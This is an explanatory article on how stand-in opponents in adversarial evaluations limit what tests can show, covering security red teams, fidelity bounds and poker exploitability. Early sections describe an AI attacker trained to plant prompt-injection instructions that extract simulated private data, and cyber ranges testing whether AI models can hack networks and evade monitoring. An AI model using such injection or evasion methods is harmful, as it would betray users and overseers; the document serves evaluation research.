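# How the fidelity of learned opponent models limits what adversarial evaluations can show

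## Stand-in opponents and what they are used to test

An adversarial evaluation is a test in which a person or program tries to make a system fail. For example, a security firm may break into a bank's network to find out whether the bank notices, or an AI developer may pay people to coax forbidden answers out of a chatbot before its release. The tested system is the AI system, defence or plan whose performance the evaluators want to measure. Evaluators seldom test it against the opponent it will face in use. They usually rely on a stand-in opponent, which may be a script, a trained program, a language model instructed to play a part, or a hired human.

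Much of the vocabulary comes from security exercises, in which red is the adversary and blue is one's own side. The glossary entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a red team as a group authorized to emulate a potential adversary's attack, a blue team as the group that defends against it, and a white team as the neutral referees.

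Evaluators can rarely test against the real opponent. A criminal gang will not explain its methods to a bank, and a foreign general staff will not send officers to play themselves in a wargame. Other opponents are available but expensive. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) rate human testers as the most effective source of attacks tailored to a particular language-model defence, but add that large-scale testing with them is expensive. Some opponents do not exist yet. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for hacking ability, was building test networks for attackers based on AI agents even though, as Ghanem (2025) remarked in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, it was hardly seeing such attackers in the wild, if at all.

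### How stand-ins are made

The simplest stand-in is a script, a sequence of moves that a person writes in advance. The *Adversary Emulation Library* (2020), from the American non-profit MITRE, is a public collection of these scripts. Each full plan imitates one named group, such as the payment-card thieves FIN6, from first entering a network to stealing data. Smaller plans imitate a single behaviour that many groups share, such as clearing the logs. Much of a script's appeal is that a defender can run it again next month and compare the results. However, it cannot react to a defence that its author did not foresee.

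Other stand-ins learn a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. One way to learn a policy is self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. Self-play requires the rules of the game and a way to score the result, but no records of real opponents. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a very large training run of this sort at OpenAI. The attacker is a language model that learns prompt injection, which means planting instructions in an email, web page or file that another AI system will read. In each round, the training program picks a task, a defending model and a place where the attacker may insert text, and it sets the attacker a goal, such as extracting simulated private data. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, revises them and submits one. The attacker earns a reward if its attack follows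 the rules and achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. The program then updates both models. This is self-play in a loose sense, because the defenders are a varied set of models and not exact copies of the attacker.

Where records of an opponent's behaviour exist, a modeller can fit a policy to them instead. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys the methods. The modeller estimates P(a | H), the probability that the opponent chooses action a after H, the history so far. Sometimes counting is enough. If a card player raised the bet in 50 of the 200 recorded times they were in a certain position, the model raises there with probability 0.25. But long histories almost never repeat exactly, so the modeller has to decide which features of the past matter. Albrecht and Stone warn that predictions can be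 very unreliable when those features are unknown and the method cannot reconstruct them. Many early methods also assumed that the opponent never changes its behaviour, because tracking a changing opponent is harder.

A learned opponent model is a stand-in produced by training. It can be trained through self-play, which rewards winning, or by fitting it to records, which rewards resembling the recorded behavior.

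A quicker method, which needs no further training, is to instruct a language model to play the opponent, telling it who the opponent is and what it wants. The result then depends heavily on the instruction. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), a review of 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, finds that instructions to human and AI testers vary along thirteen dimensions. They range from a single line to several hundred words, and from asking for any harmful behaviour to naming one area, such as medicine. Stephen Worman and Bryan Rooney, who study wargames at the RAND Corporation, have a more basic concern about what they call an "adversary-in-a-box". In Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?* they point out that even an expert human team playing a foreign power differs from the real one, and that giving the role to a machine adds further divergence.

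Human red teams remain the most elaborate stand-ins. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a rulebook for mock attacks on financial firms, has intelligence specialists study which real attackers threaten the firm and write scenarios based on them. Testers then carry out at least three of these scenarios against the firm's live systems over a minimum of twelve weeks, while nearly all of its staff know nothing of the test. The scenarios should rest on what is realistic "rather than theoretically possible", though one may be speculative. Because of the cost, a firm normally runs such a test about every three years.

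### Two questions a test may ask

Suppose that a tested system has stopped nine attacks in ten. What the figure is worth depends on what the evaluators wanted to know.

Evaluators may want to know how a system will fare against a particular opponent, such as a specific gang, a specific navy, or the customers who try to cheat a specific shop. The stand-in then needs behavioural fidelity, meaning that its choices closely match those the real opponent would make in the same situations, including the clumsy ones. Or evaluators may want to know how the system would fare against the worst opponent it could meet. The stand-in then needs strength, which is how close it comes to the most damaging play possible against the tested system, even if no real person would play that way.

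Carlini, Athalye and colleagues make this distinction in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which gives advice on testing machine-learning models against adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has designed to cause errors. They write that protecting a specific spam detector from an attacker who cannot see inside it calls for a very different evaluation from measuring the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision. Although the car may have no attacker, imagining one is still useful to its makers because random testing is so poor at finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure, while an attacker that searches for failures may find one quickly.

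Albrecht and Stone recount that the standard method in chess programs was to choose each move as if the opponent played perfectly. This is safe, but real players have biases and limited time to think. Researchers saw that a program that accounted for these limits could do better against such players than one that assumed perfect play.

Test data can represent the opponents a system usually faces without representing the worst one it could face. In an invented example, a bank tests a new fraud filter on 10,000 payments from last year that turned out to be thefts, and the filter blocks 9,400 of them. If the same thieves carry on in the same way, the bank can expect to stop about 94% of their attempts, at least of the kind it eventually discovers, so the records are a decent stand-in for those thieves. But if the filter never examines payments below 30 euros, and nobody stole such small sums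 last year, the score would be 94% with or without that gap, which makes the records useless as a stand-in for the worst thief the bank could meet.

The bank might instead hire experts, give them the filter's code and ask them to get money out. They find the gap within a week, and after that every payment goes through. This result is useful for judging what the worst opponent could do, but it would be a very poor forecast of next quarter's losses, because the ordinary thief has no copy of the code and may never think to look for a threshold.

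Even the forecast from old records has a weakness, which also affects many of the settings where people use learned opponents. The records come from thieves who faced last year's filter. Behavioural fidelity means matching the opponent's choices in the situations that the new filter creates, and the records may not cover those situations, because a thief whose old method stops working will try something else.

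A system that withstands the most damaging play also withstands everything milder under the same rules, so it can seem that only the worst opponent matters. Game theorists call the amount a player loses to its worst opponent its exploitability. For claims about worst-case robustness, Nasr and colleagues want the strongest possible attacker, with no artificial limit on its computing. But defenders may then put a lot of work into stopping attacks that never come. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes that complaint about research on systems that detect network intrusions. Many researchers test such detectors with attacks that use gradients, the internal quantities showing how each small change to an input alters the output. The paper points out that a real intruder has no access to a deployed detector's gradients, and that there is no concrete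 evidence that one has ever used them to evade detection. This is a fair objection to treating the gradient attacker as a realistic model of intruders, but a weaker argument for ignoring that attacker altogether, since the evidence can only cover intrusions that somebody noticed and analysed.

### The parts of a stand-in that can be wrong

A stand-in can differ from the opponent it replaces in its goals, knowledge of the tested system, access to that system, available actions, skill, budget, and ability to adapt. Security researchers set out their assumptions about these traits in a threat model, which describes the attacker a defence is supposed to withstand.

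A stand-in opponent's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where a defender may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless. If the stand-in were rewarded for getting harmless programs flagged as malicious, the resulting failure rate would be of no use to this defender.

Attackers' knowledge and access are described on a standard scale. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge and perhaps only the ability to send queries, and grey-box when it falls in between. They justify white-box attacks as a test against worst-case adversaries and call black-box attacks the most practical, so the choice of access favours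 one of the two questions. Actual designs often mix the two. Wallace and colleagues meant GPT-Red's threat model to represent a realistic attacker, and they limit it to altering one tool response or a few unprivileged files. Yet after a trial attack, GPT-Red sometimes sees the defender's whole run, often with the probabilities the defender assigned to its own words, which is more than most outsiders could expect to see.

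The most common flaw in the list of available actions is that it is too short. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which compares AI red-teaming with the older practice in network security, criticises AI red teams for attacking only the model when there is an easier way to achieve the same goal. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that organisations being tested often give red teams too few resources and restrict what they may attack, which can create a false sense of security.

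AI developers' safety policies often leave an attacker's skill vague. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected every description of an attacker, for weapons of mass destruction and for hacking, from the policies of twelve developers. Several policies mention "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor at all. Magic's policy is at the other extreme, describing a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. An evaluator could build a stand-in from that description, and a critic could check whether the stand-in matched it.

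An opponent's budget covers money, time and the number of attempts. Zhang asks whether an evaluator should count success within five tries or within a hundred, a choice that can change the result. If an attack works 2% of the time and each try is independent, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in five tries and 87% in a hundred. Human testers are usually short of time. The ECB acknowledges that real attackers may have months to prepare and no legal or ethical limits, so its framework allows a "leg-up", in which the firm gives the testers information or access that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time. This makes the stand-in deliberately unrealistic in how it gets information or access, to offset the unrealistically short time it has.

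The last part is adaptation, which means changing the method of attack in response to the defence. A script or a fixed list of old attacks cannot do this. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of attacks on AI systems that predict the results of actions, concludes that testing only a fixed disturbance against a fixed defence cannot support a claim of robustness to an attacker who knows the defence or can keep trying. Carlini and colleagues consider such evaluations to be of very limited use.

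How much an error in the stand-in matters depends on what the evaluation is for. If the aim is to predict how a particular opponent will behave, a stand-in with too much skill misleads as surely as one with too little. If the aim is to test a system against the worst opponent, the main problem is a stand-in that is too weak, because its failure to break the system is easy to mistake for safety. A stand-in can also be too powerful for this test if it goes outside the threat model. Such an attack may be worth knowing about, but Carlini and colleagues do not count it as a break of a defence that never claimed to stop it.

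### When the stand-in is the defender

The stand-in can also play the defender, which is the role someone has to emulate when the tested system is an AI model that may be able to break into networks. Ghanem observed that the usual exercises, in which a player hunts for a hidden string of text on a vulnerable server, very rarely include good defensive monitoring. Yet he would probably want to check first whether a model can avoid being caught.

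Evaluators have therefore turned to cyber ranges, which are isolated networks of real or virtual machines for practising or testing attack and defence. AISI built one that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that attackers suffered no consequences for setting off alerts. In effect, the stand-in defender never watches or responds. A model that takes over the network has shown that it can chain the steps together, but its success rate probably overstates how well it would do against a network with staff on watch, and the test provides no way to work out by how much. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI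 is now building harder evaluations with active defences.

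## What a score against a stand-in can prove

Let u(p, s) be the expected score of a tested system with policy p against an opponent with policy s, averaged over a very large number of encounters. Higher scores are better for the system. The score might be chips won per hand of poker, or 1 for each attack the system stops and 0 for each that gets through. A test estimates u(p, s) for one stand-in s. Evaluators want to know either u(p, r), where r is the policy of a particular real opponent, or the lowest score that any opponent within the rules could force on the system.

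The worst case is the simpler of the two. The best response to p is the opponent policy that does best against p. When one side's gain is the other's loss, as in all the games below, the best response also drives the system's score lowest. The worst-case score is therefore the minimum of u(p, s) over every permitted s. Since a minimum cannot exceed any value in its range, the score against any permitted stand-in is an upper bound on the worst-case score. If a filter stops 90% of a stand-in's attacks, it would stop at most 90% of the worst opponent's attacks and may stop none.

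Exploitability expresses the same thing relative to optimal play. Let v be the value of the game, which is the score that an optimal policy can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, define the exploitability of p as

ex(p) = max over s of [v − u(p, s)].

Any single stand-in supplies one of the values inside that maximum, so v − u(p, s) is a lower bound on exploitability. If v is 0 and the system loses 0.3 points per game to the stand-in, its exploitability is at least 0.3. If the system instead beats the stand-in, the bound is negative and therefore useless, because exploitability is never negative. When evaluators have tried several stand-ins, the system's lowest score gives the tightest bound, and averaging over strong and weak attackers loosens it.

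### Why a success proves more than a failure

A successful attack demonstrates a weakness because it is an example of an opponent policy that succeeds. This holds whether the stand-in found the attack by luck, from an expert's hint or through a year of computing, as long as the attack still works when repeated and the stand-in used only the access that the threat model allows.

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) train an attacker against one fixed game-playing program. Because the program's policy is fixed, the game becomes an ordinary learning problem with a single learner, and standard reinforcement learning can search for the best response. They let the attacker consult the program's policy during its search, which is fair in a worst-case test because a best response is defined against a given policy. They did not let it search using the opponent's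 actual hidden cards, because an attacker that knew those cards could beat policies that no legal player could beat, and its wins would not be evidence of exploitability.

An attack can fail because the weakness does not exist or because the search missed it. Timbers and colleagues trained attackers against successive versions of a chess program. The attacker learned to beat the version saved after 50,000 batches of training, but not those saved after 100,000 or more. The researchers believe it failed against the later versions because it never won a first game and so had no wins to learn from, not because those versions were secure. The program was not especially strong, since without look-ahead its move-choosing network could not beat Stockfish, a standard chess engine, on its lowest setting.

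Their poker experiments tested how much a search can miss by using very simple policies whose exploitability they could calculate. Against a player who matches every bet, the trained attacker found a way to win 1.61 big blinds per game (a big blind is a unit of betting), which is 69% of the possible 2.33. An older method called local best response, which looks only a short way ahead and uses a hand-written poker rule, found 99%. It did so well because its rule assumes that the opponent will match every bet. Against a player who acts at random, the trained attacker found 99% of the weakness and the older method found 65%. An evaluator with only one of these attackers would have badly underestimated one of the two weaknesses, and nothing in the results would have shown the error.

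Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. They suggest also looking at how much training an attacker needs to find a winning method. For a security evaluator, that effort may matter more than whether an attack exists.

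### What a run of failures means

Suppose a stand-in makes 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds. If its true success rate per attempt is f, the probability of that outcome is (1 − f)^1000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives f ≈ 0.003, so the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 0.3% per attempt. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success in more than 95% of such tests. For other sample sizes with no successes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

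An attack success rate below a limit of 0.3% can still be a serious problem. An attacker with a true success rate of 0.03% has about a 74% chance of failing all 1,000 test attempts (0.9997^1000 ≈ 0.74). If the same attacker later makes 10,000 attempts on the deployed system, the chance of at least one success is about 95%.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often are not. If the 1,000 attempts are 100 rewordings of each of ten ideas, and all the rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the test contains only ten independent observations, and the upper limit is about 26% per idea.

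The limit applies only to the attacker that made the attempts. If a script fails 10,000 times, the limit on its success rate drops to about 0.03%, but the evaluators learn nothing about a cleverer attacker. More trials reduce the uncertainty in u(p, s) without bringing s any closer to the best response.

### How close a model of one opponent has to be

Evaluators who care about a particular opponent r need to bound the difference between u(p, r) and u(p, s). They can do this if the stand-in s is close enough to r.

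Call the full record of one encounter a play. Against the tested system, r and s each make some plays more likely than others. The total variation distance D between these two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Let R be the range of scores, from the worst possible to the best. Then

|u(p, r) − u(p, s)| ≤ R × D.

This is because the plays that are more likely with r than with s gain a total probability of D, and the remaining plays lose the same amount. The average score changes most when all the gained probability goes to plays with the best possible score and all the lost probability comes from plays with the worst, which gives a change of R × D.

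Nobody can observe D directly, but it follows from errors at single steps. Suppose that the opponent makes T choices in a play and that, in every situation, the total variation distance between r's next choice and s's next choice is at most e. Now imagine running the two opponents side by side, with the same random numbers for everything else, and matching up their random choices so that they agree as often as possible. As long as they have agreed so far, they face the same situation, and the chance that they differ at the next step is at most e. The chance that they agree all the way through is at least (1 − e)^T. Hence

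D ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^T ≤ T × e.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which is about training a policy in small, safe steps, uses the same argument to compare a policy with a slightly altered version of itself. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove a closely related result for imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy recorded behaviour. They show that the gap in score between the copy and the original is at most R times the chance that the two ever choose differently.

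With e = 0.001 and T = 100, T × e is 0.1, so the score against the stand-in could be wrong by up to a tenth of the range. If the system stopped 90% of the stand-in's attacks, it would stop at least 80% of the real opponent's. An error of one choice in a hundred (e = 0.01) would be very good for a model of a human attacker, but T × e is then 1, so the simple bound rules out nothing. The tighter bound, 1 − 0.99^100, is about 0.63, so a measured 90% would guarantee only that the real figure was above 26%.

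These bounds are upper limits, and the actual error may be much smaller, because many differences between a stand-in and the real opponent hardly affect the outcome. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a version of the bound that takes this into account. If a wrong choice, followed by the real opponent's usual behaviour, can change the final score by at most c, the error is at most c × T × e. When c is 2% of the range, e = 0.01 over 100 steps allows an error of only 2% of the range. A c that small might fit a fraudster whose emails vary slightly in wording, but for an intruder who can open the whole network with one unusual command, c is the full range.

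### Why old records may not help

The bound is useful only if e is small in the situations the tested system creates. Records made against an earlier system may not cover those situations, as with the bank's new fraud filter. If a model reproduces every recorded choice but the new system creates an unrecorded situation in 30% of plays, D could be as large as 0.3.

In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) recorded a million games played by a poker program called Orange, built a model of Orange from the records, and computed a policy to beat the model. Records of Orange playing against itself were "of no use" for this purpose. They were accurate about the positions Orange usually reaches, but Orange's style of play kept it out of many others. In those positions the model had no data and fell back on a default action, matching the bet. The counter-policy led the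 real Orange into them, and Orange acted differently from the model. Records of Orange against a crude program that never folds worked much better, because they covered far more of the game.

One mistake can also lead to others within a single play. Ross and colleagues describe a copy that errs with probability e in the situations the original visits. After its first mistake, the copy may be in a situation the original never reached, and may then go wrong at every later step. The expected number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as T² × e. For 100 steps and e = 0.001, that is ten mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes. (This agrees with the bound above, since ten is a tenth of the 100 possible mistakes.) Their remedy, DAgger, is to let the copy act, ask the original what it would have done in each situation the copy reached, and retrain the copy on the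 answers, which works well only when the original is willing to answer.

Foster and colleagues are more optimistic about learning from records alone. They analyse a common training method that penalises the model for giving low probability to the recorded choices. If the original never randomises, and the set of candidate models does not grow with the length of play, T, the guaranteed limit on the gap in score shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n recorded plays, and T matters only through the range of the total score. If the original does randomise, the gap may shrink only as 1/√n. For their main results, they assume that the original's policy is among the candidates and that the copy will act in the same environment as the original. For a stand-in opponent, the tested system is part of that environment, so the guarantee no longer applies when the developers replace the system.

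Real opponents, like the bank's thieves, may also change their policy once they meet a new system. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) considers an opponent who plays one way at first so that the other side forms a false model, then exploits the response. It also notes that a slightly wrong model does only slight harm, which is consistent with the fidelity bound. But even a lot of data about one fixed system doesn't show how an opponent will behave after studying its replacement.

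### Hedging against a wrong model in rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through completely. A win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. In this example, an opponent model fitted to records of one player plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

Consider testing two systems against the model. The first always plays paper. It wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time, for an expected score of +0.25, which is the highest any policy can get against the model. The second plays all three moves with equal probability and scores 0, so the first ranks higher in this test. But an opponent who always plays scissors beats the first system every time, for a score of −1, while the second has an expected score of 0 against any opponent. Since the value of the game is 0, the exploitability of always playing paper is 1 and that of uniform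 play is 0.

Suppose the real player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 35%. The total variation distance from the model is 0.1 and the range of scores is 2, so the score against the model could be off by up to 0.2. Against the real player, always playing paper earns 0.40 − 0.35 = +0.05, which is 0.2 below the test result, so the error equals the fidelity bound. If another 2.5 percentage points moved from rock to scissors, always playing paper would do no better than uniform play.

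Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling propose a compromise for someone who has a model but does not fully trust it. In their example, this person has modelled an earlier version of a rival's poker program and expects the new version to play 75% of hands as before. Their modified game requires the opponent to follow the model with probability q (p in their notation) and otherwise leaves it free to do anything. A chance event decides which kind of opponent the system faces, and only the opponent sees the result. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the free opponent as rational and aware of the system's beliefs. The system's policy in an equilibrium of this game is a restricted Nash response. At q = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium policy, and at q = 1 it is a best response to the model.

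In the modified game, always playing paper earns 0.25q − (1 − q), or 1.25q − 1, and uniform play earns 0, so always playing paper is better only when q exceeds 0.8. More generally, if one system scores G more than another against the model and L less in the worst case, it is the better choice when q exceeds L/(G + L). This threshold is useful to calculate before choosing a system based on a test, but outside small games evaluators seldom know either system's worst case, so they seldom know L.

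The restricted Nash response itself need not be either of these two systems. For middling values of q it is a mixture of one third rock and two thirds paper:

| Policy | Score against the model | Worst-case score | Restricted Nash response when q is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of each move | 0 | 0 | below 2/3 |
| One third rock, two thirds paper | +0.17 | −0.33 | between 2/3 and 8/9 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 | above 8/9 |

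The mixture keeps two thirds of the gain against the model with a third of the exploitability. A simpler hedge is to toss a biased coin before each game and play either always-paper or the uniform policy. With the coin set to give the same worst case of −0.33, that hedge earns only +0.08 against the model. Johanson and colleagues prove more generally that no policy with the same or lower exploitability does better against the model than a restricted Nash response.

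They also tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em against a set of existing programs, measuring winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. An approximate best response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 from it but lost at least 305 to each of the seven other programs. A player who folds every hand loses 750. A restricted Nash response to A60, with q chosen to keep exploitability near 100 in a simplified version of the game, won only 582 from A60 but lost no more than 45 to any of the others.

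This hedge still depends on a sensible choice of q. In the later experiments with Orange, Johanson and Bowling found that raising q kept improving results against the model, but eventually worsened results against the real Orange. With fewer than 100,000 recorded games, trusting the model more made the policy easier to exploit and less profitable. Their improved method adjusts this trust in each situation according to how much data the model has there.

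In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) describe a safety guarantee that does not depend on the opponent model. Their program uses the model to propose a policy, then computes the exact best response to that policy in the full game and discards the policy if its exploitability exceeds a set budget. A wrong model can therefore reduce winnings but cannot push expected losses past the limit. In Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, the program's exploitability was 0.15, while a coin-tossing hedge with the same model and the same degree of trust reached 2.04. An evaluator who can run such a check can learn the worst case without a faithful stand-in. But the calculation must cover the whole game tree, which is practical for miniature poker but not for a corporate network.

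### When rankings depend on the opponent

A game is non-transitive when results can run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. In such a game, calling a player "stronger" is meaningful only if you specify the opponent.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) contrasts transitive games with cyclic ones. In a transitive game, each player has a single rating and the result depends only on the difference between ratings, so any stand-in would put the candidates in the right order and evaluators could choose whichever was easiest to build. In a cyclic game, improving against one opponent can mean getting worse against another.

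A stand-in that plays perfectly by the usual standard can be a poor test, because optimal play protects a player from losing but does not specifically target an opponent's mistakes. Uniform play is optimal in rock-paper-scissors, but it averages 0 against always-paper, so the score doesn't show that always-paper is as exploitable as a policy can be. Timbers and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Leduc hold'em, where a nearly optimal program won only about 30% of what a best response would have won against a badly trained one. Testing the worst case requires an opponent that adapts to the system being tested.

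Most real games lie between the two extremes. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) examined nine games and found a mixture of skill and cycles. The cycles were largest among middling players and shrank towards the strongest play. They also proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies, though these are weak policies that people would be unlikely to use. Attackers trained against superhuman Go programs have since given reason to think that cycles may still matter when both sides are very good.

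Cycles can also affect the ranking of language models. On some leaderboards, a language model acting as judge compares each candidate's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, which stands in for the opponent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that clear-cut cycles among whole models were mild, but on average only 61% of models kept the same rank when one baseline was replaced with another. The problem was worst among models of similar ability, the ones people most want a leaderboard to separate.

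Replacing the stand-in as the tested systems improve only partly solves the problem. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) use language models to write game-playing programs. They expect programs tested against a fixed opponent to overfit to its flaws, so when progress against the current opponent levels off, they make the best program so far the next opponent. In a cyclic game, though, a later program can lose to the first opponent even if each new opponent beat the one before it. For their final comparisons, Li and colleagues use rating methods that allow for cycles.

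Such ratings reflect only the players in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of someone who has seen rock play paper but has never seen scissors. Paper wins every time, and nothing in the results suggests that a third move exists.

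## Poker and other games where the worst opponent can be computed

In a small enough game, a computer can calculate the best response to a fixed policy exactly. No opponent can do better against that policy, so the result gives its true worst-case score. Researchers can then compare this score with the estimates they get from substitute opponents.

### How the calculation works

In an invented card game, the pot holds 2 chips, and the tested system has a strong or a weak card with equal probability and may bet 1 chip. It always bets with a strong card and bets half the time with a weak one, so a third of its bets are bluffs. An opponent who matches a bet wins 3 chips a third of the time and loses 1 chip two thirds of the time, for an average gain of a third of a chip. Folding gains nothing, so the best response is to match. If the system bluffed with fewer than one in three of its weak cards,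 the best response would be to fold.

The opponent cannot see the card, so it must make the same choice whether the card is strong or weak. In a longer game, the computer starts with the last decisions and works backwards. At each decision, it weights the possible hidden cards by how likely the system's policy was to reach that point with them. It then calculates the average result of each action, keeps the best, and uses that value to evaluate the decision before it.

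*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) uses a compact form of this calculation. Each player's policy becomes a list of numbers, one for each sequence of that player's own actions. If the lists are x and y and the matrix A holds the payoffs, the expected score is xᵀAy. With y fixed, Ay is a list of payoffs, and one backward pass finds the x with the highest expected score. This form is about 1,000 times smaller than the full game tree. For games with millions of distinct situations, the calculation takes 30 to 90 seconds.

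The work grows with the number of decision points, which rules out most games that people care about. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which every bet has a fixed size, has about 10^14 decision points, and Timbers and colleagues call the exact calculation barely feasible for that game. No-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, has about 10^160, and Go has about 10^170. A computer that processed a trillion decision points per second would need about 10^148 seconds for no-limit hold'em.

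### Tournament results and worst cases in poker

*Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) made it practical to compute the worst-case opponent for a limit hold'em program. Its method can often avoid going through the whole game tree, and it divides easily among many processors. Before that, researchers could study worst-case play only in toy games. Now they could compare a poker program's exact exploitability with its results against other programs. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) cites this work as showing no discernible relationship between the two. The opponents in those matches were serious attempts at strong play, but doing well against them revealed little about the worst case.

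No-limit hold'em was still far too large to solve or to check. Program designers usually relied on abstraction. They treated similar hands as the same hand, allowed only a few bet sizes, solved the much smaller game that resulted, and translated every real situation into it. This reduced 10^160 situations to roughly 10^14.

Local best response, the older method that Timbers and colleagues compared with their trained attacker, probes such programs with little computation. Lisý and Bowling (2016) introduced it in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, and Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) explain its steps in *OpenHoldem*, a set of tools for testing poker programs. The probe has access to the program's policy. It starts each hand by treating every pair of private cards the program could hold as equally likely, then updates those probabilities after each of the program's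 actions, because the program acts differently with different cards. On its turn, it picks the action that would earn the most if nobody bet again for the rest of the hand. Because it plans only one action ahead, it may win much less than a true best response would.

The standard unit is a thousandth of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). Professionals regard a winning margin of 50 as sizable, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. Moravčík and colleagues report these winnings for the probe:

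| Program | Probe may only fold or match bets | Probe's best result in four set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −424 | 2,403 |
| Always fold | 250 | 750 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 |

The first three programs had entered the Annual Computer Poker Competition, and Act1 and Slumbot had come second and third in its latest round. All three group similar hands, and each loses more than 3 big blinds per hand to the probe, over four times as much as a player who always folds. They can lose more because that player risks only the forced bets, while they can lose a whole stack of 200 big blinds through one bad decision.

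This kind of program had looked much less exploitable against human opponents. In 2015 a team of professionals beat Claudico, another program built by abstraction, by 91. The comparison is loose because Claudico is not in the table, but the professionals also did not know the program's exact probabilities, which was the probe's main advantage.

The probe's winnings depend heavily on which bets it is allowed to make. Against Slumbot it won 522 when it could only fold or match bets, and 4,020 when, in the last two rounds, it could also bet the size of the pot or everything it had. Allowing 56 bet sizes in those rounds lowered its winnings to 3,763. More options can never hurt a true best response, but the probe may take a small gain now and miss a larger mistake its opponent would make later.

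### The probe that lost to DeepStack

DeepStack recalculates its play at each decision instead of storing a policy for a simplified game. It looks a few actions ahead and uses neural networks to estimate the value of play beyond that point. After a correction for luck, it beat 33 professional players by an average of 486 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 44,852 hands. The local best response probe lost to it in all four set-ups, by between 383 and 775 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

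A losing probe gives only a negative lower bound on exploitability, so the program that beat it may still be highly exploitable. Full Cards is an example. It plays a solution to a simplified game that treats every hand separately but includes only a few bet sizes. (Even with a smaller stack of 100 big blinds, solving that game took about 14 processor-years.) When the probe could only fold or match bets, its results against Full Cards and DeepStack were almost identical, at −424 and −428. It also lost to Full Cards when it could use the bet sizes in the simplified game. When it tried other sizes, it won 2,403. An evaluator who stopped after the first two set-ups would have seen no weakness in Full Cards, although it lost more in the third than it would have by always folding.

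The probe also failed to beat DeepStack with unusual bet sizes, which is evidence that DeepStack lacks this particular flaw. One set-up also targeted the stage of the hand where DeepStack relies most on its neural networks, and the probe lost by 602. Moravčík and colleagues say that the tests do not prove DeepStack flawless, and that finding its weaknesses would take a more sophisticated search.

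A theorem also limits DeepStack's exploitability. If the program's value estimates are off by less than ε and it runs T rounds of calculation at each decision, its exploitability is below k₁ε + k₂/√T, where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. But to play at human speed, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes as it looks ahead, and the guarantee doesn't hold with that shortcut. So neither the theorem nor the probe gives an upper limit on the exploitability of the program that played the professionals.

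### Training an attacker in place of the exact calculation

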